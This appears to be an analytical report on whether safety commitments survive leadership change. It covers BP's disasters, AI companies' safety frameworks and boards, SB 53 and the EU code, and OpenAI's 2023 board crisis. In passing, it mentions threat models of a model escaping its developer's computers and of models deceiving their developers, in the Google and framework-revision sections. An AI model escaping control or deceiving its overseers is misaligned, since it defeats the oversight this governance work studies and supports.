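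Hospitals offer a more direct test of replacing the person at the top. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, followed chief executives who moved between English public hospitals. They found little evidence that the choice of chief executive affected a wide range of results, including deaths after heart attacks. English hospital chiefs often leave after a few years, and ministers limit what they can do, so the finding may not apply to a private company with a powerful founder. It does show that a large, complicated organisation can keep working in much the same way when its leaders change.

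### BP after Texas City

BP changed its chief executive between two disasters, and official investigators examined both. On 23 March 2005, operators at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board attributed the accident partly to BP's senior management. BP had aimed to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair.

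At the board's urging, BP asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. In January 2007, the panel reported that BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had wrongly taken its low injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel also singled out John Browne, who had run BP since 1995 and was well known for his leadership on climate change. It thought the refineries would probably have been safer if he had led as visibly on preventing major accidents.

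Tony Hayward replaced Browne in May 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. BP began to replace its patchwork of local safety systems with a single operating management system. An independent expert checked whether the refineries were carrying out the Baker panel's recommendations and reported to BP's board. BP's recorded injuries fell from 0.48 per 200,000 hours worked in 2007 to 0.34 in 2009, though the panel had warned against relying on this kind of measure. Progress at Texas City was slower. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $87 million, mostly because it believed BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion, but BP disputed this.

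On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

*Deep Water*, the presidential commission's 2011 report on the blowout, described a project nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, on which BP and its contractors made a series of risky decisions, most of which saved time. The last chance to prevent the disaster was a test in which the crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether oil and gas were leaking in. The readings showed a leak, but the crew convinced themselves there was another explanation. Neither BP nor Transocean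 had a procedure for running or interpreting this test or had formally trained the crew to do it. BP also had no adequate way to check the risks of late changes to its plans. Three days before the explosion, the BP manager in charge of the rig's operations warned his boss that staff on board felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants".

Several things limited the effect of Hayward's promise on the rig. The Baker panel had studied refineries, so neither its recommendations nor the independent expert covered drilling. The Deepwater Horizon's crew worked mainly under Transocean's safety system. A document was meant to connect that system to BP's, but the Chemical Safety Board found that it covered only six personal safety topics, such as when to wear fall protection. Hayward told Congress in June 2010 that he had taken no part in decisions about the well, and that BP drilled hundreds of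 wells a year.

Hayward's stance may also have changed less than his words suggest. BP cut its costs by more than $4 billion in 2009, and staff who judged a leader's priorities by his spending could reasonably conclude that saving money came first. The public record does not show whether he was willing to give up much profit for safety. Either way, three years later this rig had no test procedure or training course that reflected the new priority.

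The budget cuts under Browne had reached the Texas City refinery much more reliably. A budget cut affects a plant as soon as its managers have less to spend, but a new emphasis on safety has no effect until somebody turns it into equipment, procedures and training. Paul O'Neill did this at Alcoa partly by giving managers a specific task with a 24-hour deadline. BP's experience suggests that a leader who cares less about safety than their predecessor can change an organisation faster than one who cares more.

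The blowout by itself is weak evidence that Hayward's reforms failed. Even if they had halved BP's yearly risk of a major accident from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one in three years would still have been 27%, compared with 49% without the reforms. The investigators' findings about procedures and training are much more informative than the accident itself. The commission also blamed Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton, and thought the problems ran through the whole industry, so a more determined chief executive at BP might not have prevented the disaster.

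Bob Dudley, who took over from Hayward in October 2010, set up a separate safety division with its own experts inside BP's operating units. These experts reported to head office instead of to production managers, and they could intervene in technical work. The Columbia investigators had recommended much the same separation to NASA seven years earlier.

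## What AI companies' rules let a chief executive change

Bob Dudley set up BP's safety division on his own authority, and a later chief executive could have closed it the same way. The heads of AI companies have similar freedom over some safeguards and much less over others. A few paragraphs in each company's safety framework determine how far the framework binds the chief executive. An outsider can compare companies by asking who can amend the framework, who can waive it, who appoints and removes those people, and whom they must tell outside the company.

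This section is based on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and the Risk Management Framework (August 2025) of Elon Musk's company xAI. It covers the companies' own rules and agreements, not the duties that legislation adds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
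| Who can amend the framework | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and one other officer, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from a staff group | Google's management | xAI's management |
| Who can waive it | The chief executive and the same officer judge whether a risk is acceptable; in one case the board and the trust must agree | The chief executive or a delegate can accept a remaining risk; a foundation committee can halt the release | Internal councils judge whether a risk is acceptable | xAI's management |
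| Who appoints and removes them | The board, with four of seven directors elected by the trust and three by a vote the founders control | The company's board, which the foundation elects | Alphabet's board, which its two founders can elect | Musk, through his votes in the parent company |
| Whom outside they must tell | The public, by the day a new version takes effect | Two state attorneys general, before major changes of governance | Nobody | Nobody |

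### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, elects directors through Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes how the trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects four of seven.

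Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has no vote on who joins the company's trust. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. The trust has five places, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A group that picks its own successors can keep its convictions for decades, but if it loses them, nobody else can easily correct it.

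The trust's main power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a launch, the trustees would normally have to elect directors willing to overrule Amodei or dismiss him as chief executive.

Four votes out of seven would be enough for that, but the margin is thin. In early October 2026 one of the trust's seats on the board was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie. One vacancy was therefore enough, on paper, to give Amodei the deciding vote in a dispute between the two groups. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats now carries an additional approval requirement,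 so the trust may not be free to fill all four as it likes.

The listing strengthened the founders. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and outside investors with preferred shares elected one. Shareholders now elect all three in a single vote, and the co-founders' joint company controls 50.1% of that vote through one special share, Class F. If most of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The prospectus warns buyers that they will generally not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". They can still sell their shares, and in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole arrangement.

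Anthropic justifies this control by the founders' personal qualities. A draft of the prospectus called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). This is an open statement of key-person dependence on more than one person. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board that supervises her brother and co-founder Dario, the chief executive.

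The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that fewer than three would remain after ten years is about 54%. At 5% a year, it is about 10%. All seven have stayed since they started Anthropic in 2021, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth. After the share lapses, public shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, because its share has no expiry date.

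Critics have long complained about shareholders' power over the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to loops, the charter contained no such power and required the trust's own consent before anyone could convert its share into ordinary stock. The power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which is still secret. Fortune (2026) described a paper favouring Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, even though a large enough majority of investors could end the trust.

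As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's rules, the founders have needed employees' support to overrule the trust since the company's listing. Employees hold a class of shares that carries votes only on certain protected matters. Amodei could not remove the trust alone, and staff who joined Anthropic because of its mission might well refuse to help him. But a chief executive who had persuaded both the founders and the employees that the trustees were wrong could probably remove it.

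Anthropic replies in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the arrangement insulates trustees from any financial interest in the company. It has also called the trust an experiment. Some override is reasonable, because an untested body that nobody could remove would carry its own dangers. Keeping the override's terms secret is harder to defend, because outsiders need them to judge how durable the trust is. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. It has no public record of opposing Amodei.

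### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

Whatever the trust could do in a crisis, ordinary decisions about dangerous models belong to two people. One is the chief executive. The other is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy day to day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models and the precautions around them.
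2. Other employees criticise the draft, and their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer.
3. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will train or release.
4. They then share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the trust.
5. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the extra risk small, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

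The last step gives the trust a real veto, which is probably the power that *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) refers to when it reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But the veto depends on whether the argument about competitors plays a major role, and the policy makes the officer responsible for questions of interpretation. Management therefore has a good deal of influence over when the veto applies. NASA had the same weakness, because programmes could avoid needing a waiver by classifying a shortfall as something else.

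The officer's position resembles that of an airline's director of safety. Anthropic promises to keep the post, but gives the officer no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The policy also has no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

Several provisions make it difficult for Anthropic's chief executive to retreat quietly from its safety commitments. To hide a danger, he would have to deceive many people, including some he did not choose. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board hears about those reports every quarter. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. The trust can demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

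Openly changing the policy is easier. The chief executive and the officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust, which can object but cannot block it. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no warning. Many of the policy's commitments are also flexible enough that the company would not need a waiver. Its safety goals are targets it grades itself on, and when it departs from a precaution described in one report, it can usually comply with the policy by disclosing the change in the next one.

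### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has ultimate control of OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to elect and remove every company director. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a foundation director, so he has a vote on the board that chooses the people who could dismiss him.

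The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the Preparedness Framework would allow the release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

These arrangements are hard to undo because OpenAI promised them to two states. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and they could have gone to court to block the reorganisation. In exchange for their agreement, OpenAI promised to keep the committee and its power to halt releases. Its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. No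 other leading AI company has entrenched a safety body in this way.

An agreement is easier to change than a statute, though. Congress would have to vote to end the independence of the Navy's reactor chief, whereas two officials could release OpenAI from its terms. A critic quoted by Fortune in June 2026 expected OpenAI to ask for such a release if its structure made a share sale difficult, and added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

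Inside the company, Altman has more freedom than Amodei. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff appointed by OpenAI's leadership, reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he names, then decides, and may accept a risk that the group wanted to reduce. Amendments to the framework follow the same steps, so they don't need board approval in advance. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this process could change.

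Kolter's committee can hold back a release, but its approval is not required for one to go ahead. Much therefore depends on whether its members hear about a problem in time and are willing to act. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever done so. A committee that never stops anything might be weak, or it might be so well respected that managers fix problems before it meets. Outsiders cannot tell which without a record of its decisions.

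In November 2026, after pausing some of its training twice that year, OpenAI added two reviews, which it described in a post called *Managing frontier AI risk*. One takes place before a research model goes to ordinary staff, and the other before it goes to the public. Each relies on a safety case, a written argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for its next use. The first review is important because a powerful model can do harm inside a company long before its release. But a chief executive could drop a procedure that exists only in a company post more easily than one the company has promised to two states.

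The most serious criticism of OpenAI's structure is that largely the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has argued that the non-profit shows no sign of imposing its own values on the business. OpenAI responds that the foundation has full legal control of the company and that its shares give it a great deal of money for its mission. Because of the overlap, Delaware required at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. This guarantees some independent voices, but the foundation's board has eight members, so the other six could outvote those two.

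### Google and xAI

DeepMind's founders failed to get a board with power over Google, and nobody has created one since. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on committees inside the company. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions. When a model reaches one, DeepMind prepares a safety case, and a governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of such bodies, two at DeepMind and one at Google. A chief executive who disliked a council's decisions could change its members or send the question to a different council.

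The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace the directors and, through them, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google therefore has founder control too, but its founders gave up their executive posts in 2019. If they noticed and cared, they could keep a safeguard that Pichai wanted to abandon, but no rule requires them to do either.

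Google's framework is also conditional, as Google warns that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Outsiders have reason to discount such a promise, since the company making it can usually find a competitor who does less. Google argues that one company's precautions do little for the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. That is true of some risks, such as help with biological weapons. It is less true of others, such as a model escaping from Google's own computers, where the damage would not depend on what competitors had released.

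xAI is a purer case of founder control. It belongs to SpaceX, which Musk runs and in which he holds a large majority of the votes. Yet in one respect xAI's framework is stricter than Google's, because it contains numbers. One of its targets is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone with access to the model can test that. But no trust, committee or outside shareholder can stop Musk from changing the figure to one in five.

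xAI's early record suggests that he would pay little for it. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework and promised a finished one within three months. It missed that deadline and released its next major model, Grok 4, in July, before the final text appeared in August. Researchers at competing companies criticised the release in public, but nobody had the power to delay it.

Defenders of founder control reply that it protects long-term aims from impatient investors. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for over a decade, and a founder with his votes could refuse a profitable but reckless launch without fear of dismissal. Anthropic's founders make the same case for their special share. But Amodei needs the agreement of other founders to use it, and the trust chooses most of the company's directors. At xAI, the outcome depends entirely on *m*, the chance that Musk changes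 his mind.

### What California and the European Union add

Law now limits all four companies, though mostly by making them follow rules they write themselves. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Each must publish a framework covering required topics, including how it judges catastrophic risk, secures its models and reviews its own decisions. It must then follow that framework and review it every year. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed legislation overriding SB 53.

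The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

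| Change a chief executive might want | Under SB 53 | Under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the level of danger at which a safeguard starts | Allowed, with publication and a reason within 30 days | Allowed if the company can still justify the remaining risk as acceptable |
| Drop a promise to pause | Allowed on the same terms | The company must still hold back a model whose risk it judges unacceptable |
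| Move a decision from a committee to the chief executive | Allowed, if the new text still describes how the company governs itself | Allowed, if someone still has the duty and the resources to oversee risk |
| Stop using outside testers | Allowed, if the new text describes the new approach | Usually not allowed for the riskiest models, with some exceptions |
| Keep the text but ignore it | Not allowed; up to $1 million per violation | Not allowed; fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
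| Have no framework | Not allowed | Not allowed |

California's rules give the public very little protection if a chief executive withdraws a promise rather than breaking it. The deadline for explaining a change starts when the change is made, so a company could loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and explain itself four weeks later. Under the EU code, the company must send regulators the full text of a revised framework within five business days and explain what changed and why. Officials can then challenge the substance of the revision. This makes the EU's rules harder for a new leader to undermine, provided that the Commission has enough experts to read what it receives.

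The fines differ even more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, about eight minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation. A finding by the attorney general would also embarrass the company and could help people suing it, and these effects may matter more than the fine.

California's SB 53 may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document the public knows best. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses separate compliance documents where its legal duties differ from the policy. A future chief executive could therefore persuade the board to weaken the policy without changing the text that California enforces. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

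A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on interpretation. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may be right, but a company that writes, interprets and rewords its own rules has considerable room to waive one without calling it a waiver.

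### Revisions under the same leader

Amodei has run Anthropic throughout the life of its policy, which makes the policy's history a good record of what can change without a succession. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the revisions. There were eight in the first three years, and these mattered most:

| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three; the board no longer approves tests in advance | Looser |
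| March 2025 | New danger thresholds, but no promise to design the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Security rules no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports and public goals; no unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
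| July 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mixed |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are convincing. It lengthened the testing interval after finding that a three-month cycle rushed its staff, who had finished one round three days late. It defended the change to the insider rule by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. The timing of that change is more awkward, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied those security rules. A 90-day delay before looser rules took effect would have kept the old standard in place for that launch.

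The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Until then, Anthropic had promised, as in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide standards "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

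Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if the company is clearly ahead in building AI that can automate AI research, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. In the first case, the promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the people who want to launch would also have a say in whether that lead still exists.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, narrowly sided with the company. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, and it welcomed the new reports, though they rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. A harsher view, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, is that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's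 decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The rewrite is consistent with both accounts, because either a sincere or a cynical leader could have found the argument about competitors persuasive.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its first framework, published in December 2023, barred the release of any model that still posed a high risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Google has mostly tightened its framework, and in 2025 it added the risks of models that deceive their developers or manipulate the public.

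From their first frameworks to December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent a little over six years under the same chief executives. Google DeepMind adds about two and a quarter years, since it published its first framework in May 2024 and Hassabis ran the company until August 2026. In those roughly eight and a half years, two of the companies loosened a central promise about when they would hold back a model, each with its sitting leader's approval. That is a rate of about 24% a year, or 12% if only Anthropic's change counts as a real retreat. The model in the first section used a 3% annual chance that a sitting leader changes their mind, which now looks too low for this industry. However, two events are very little data, and companies always meant these documents to change as they learned more.

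The bodies meant to outlast a leader did not prevent these changes either. Anthropic's board had to approve the February 2026 rewrite after consulting the trust, which gained its right to elect a majority of directors that month. There is no public sign that the board or the trust objected. Amodei may have persuaded them, since the argument about competitors is reasonable, in which case their independence from him made no difference.

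## Whether a board can overrule a chief executive

A board's power to overrule its chief executive is tested only when the two disagree. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was back in charge within five days.

### The board's powers and its reasons

A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business at the time. Its directors chose who joined the board, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Their duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

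That board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman took four votes, those of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

Sutskever had been worrying about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened when several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and at that size it would have needed a fifth vote to remove Altman.

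On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Most of the details came out later, many of them through Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Witnesses explained why the directors had dismissed Altman, but the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to do so.

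Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

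Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that, according to Toner, the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being told little. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that one warning sign for the directors was the use of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft had tested the model before OpenAI's internal safety board reviewed it.

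The complaint was therefore mainly about honesty. It still matters for safety, because directors who meet a few times a year can only oversee the launches and tests they hear about. Altman testified that the board gave him little justification beyond saying he was less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

### Five days in November

| November 2023 | The directors | Altman and his supporters |
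|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Dismiss Altman, make Murati interim chief executive and remove Brockman as chairman | Brockman and three senior researchers resign |
| Saturday 18 | Discuss a merger with Anthropic, which soon falls through | Investors and executives press for Altman's return |
| Sunday 19 | Refuse to reinstate him and choose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices |
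| Monday 20 | Sutskever publicly regrets his part and changes sides | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues; more than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow |
| Tuesday 21 | Agree late in the evening to reinstate Altman | Altman accepts a new board without a seat for himself |

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when three new outside directors also joined.

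### Why the votes were not enough

After Altman and Brockman left OpenAI's board, four directors remained, so the three outsiders still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. No court overruled them. They gave way because keeping Altman out would have meant overseeing a company that most of its staff had left.

Financial pressure worked against the board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its cash, and already had a licence to its technology. Other investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and had little reason to go ahead if the company collapsed. According to American Bazaar (2026), depositions from McCauley and Murati showed that OpenAI's leaders thought they needed outside capital. The non-profit had no comparable fund of its own to keep the business going during a dispute.

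The staff could each have taken a job elsewhere, and Microsoft's offer made a mass departure easy. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Many stood to gain from the share sale. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, though it was probably worth much less in 2023. But money was not everyone's motive, and the board could not count on support even from the people whose work most resembled its own. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for very advanced AI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Aleksander Mądry, who headed OpenAI's new team on catastrophic risks, was one of the three researchers who resigned on the Friday.

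Nearly everything the directors knew about the company came from its executives. Their case against Altman relied heavily on Murati. She was in touch with him while he was out, and Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange in which he asked her whether things were going well or badly and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." By Monday she had signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever admitted that he had not thought to check her accounts with the other people in them, and said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. A board with its own investigator could have tested the claims before acting, and would not have needed to rely on a witness who had to go on working with Altman.

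The public explanation was the only factor the directors fully controlled, and they explained little, perhaps to protect Murati and avoid a lawsuit. On Saturday an OpenAI executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and Shear later wrote that it was not over any specific disagreement on safety. The directors' one vague sentence gave employees little reason to side with them against a popular chief executive.

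According to Sutskever, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was legally defensible, because the directors' duty was to humanity rather than to the company's survival. But employees who heard that the board might let the company collapse had another reason to leave.

### Weak structure, poor execution or a mistake

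Sceptics of such boards, Hassabis among them, can read these events as proof that the structure gave the board little real power. The directors could dismiss one man, but the company's value lay in people and computers they did not control. On this reading, a longer explanation would only have delayed the result.

Sutskever's testimony supports a different reading, that the directors had the power to remove Altman but used it badly. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, made similar criticisms, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024. The old board had acted without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. It had also replaced him with an interim chief executive who did not want him gone. A board that had avoided these mistakes might have kept enough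 of the staff to stay in office through the week.

Altman's supporters think the board was wrong to remove him and that everyone benefited when the staff got the decision reversed. A review by the law firm WilmerHale partly supports them. It found that trust had broken down and that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. However, WilmerHale was working for the board that took over when Altman returned, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. A staff revolt can correct a bad decision, but employees with shares to sell are poor judges of a decision that would lower the share price.

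The board probably lost so quickly because of poor execution, but the structure was weak enough that any mistake could defeat it. Microsoft could have made its offer however well the directors had prepared. Even if they were wrong about Altman, a later board with better reasons would face the same threats from investors and staff. OpenAI's foundation can still have Altman dismissed, but more money is now at stake. By the time of the trial the company was worth $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the planned share sale of 2023. But a much bigger company may depend less on one person, and some employees who would have left in 2023 might now stay.

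A board could prepare for such a dispute by arranging four things in advance:

1. an outside investigator who reports to the directors and can interview staff in confidence;
2. a successor who has agreed to serve and knows why the board is acting;
3. a reserve of cash and a computing contract that continue through a change of leader;
4. a statement of reasons that lawyers have cleared before the announcement.

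None of these requires changing the company's charter. The computing contract would be the hardest, since the supplier may prefer the chief executive to the board.

### Safety teams after Altman's return

OpenAI had two main teams working on the dangers of future models when Altman came back. The Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike, was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI promised the team 20% of its existing computing power when it was set up in July 2023. The work was supposed to take four years. The preparedness team, under Mądry, tested whether models could help with catastrophes such as biological attacks. OpenAI had announced this team to governments that autumn, before the crisis.

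The newsletter Obsolete traced what happened to both teams up to April 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team; it also creates a Safety and Security Committee that includes Altman |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Mądry to research on AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over preparedness |
| September 2024 | The outside director Zico Kolter becomes the committee's chairman, and Altman leaves it |
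| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for very advanced AI, resigns; OpenAI disbands his team |
| March 2025 | Candela steps down to work on uses of AI in healthcare |
| April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that the Safety Advisory Group now runs the governance of this work |

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Fortune later reported that it never received the computing power it was promised. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI safely. OpenAI's leaders made the 20% pledge to a team that reported to them, so nobody who could see they were breaking it had the power to make them keep it.

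These changes do not prove that Altman set out to weaken safety work. Two of the teams closed after their leaders resigned, which is another kind of key-person dependence. Candela said he wanted to return to hands-on work. The company made the decision in Mądry's case, and a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Mądry and Candela each ran preparedness for less than nine months, whereas a director of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term, which is long enough to outlast most disputes with a superior.

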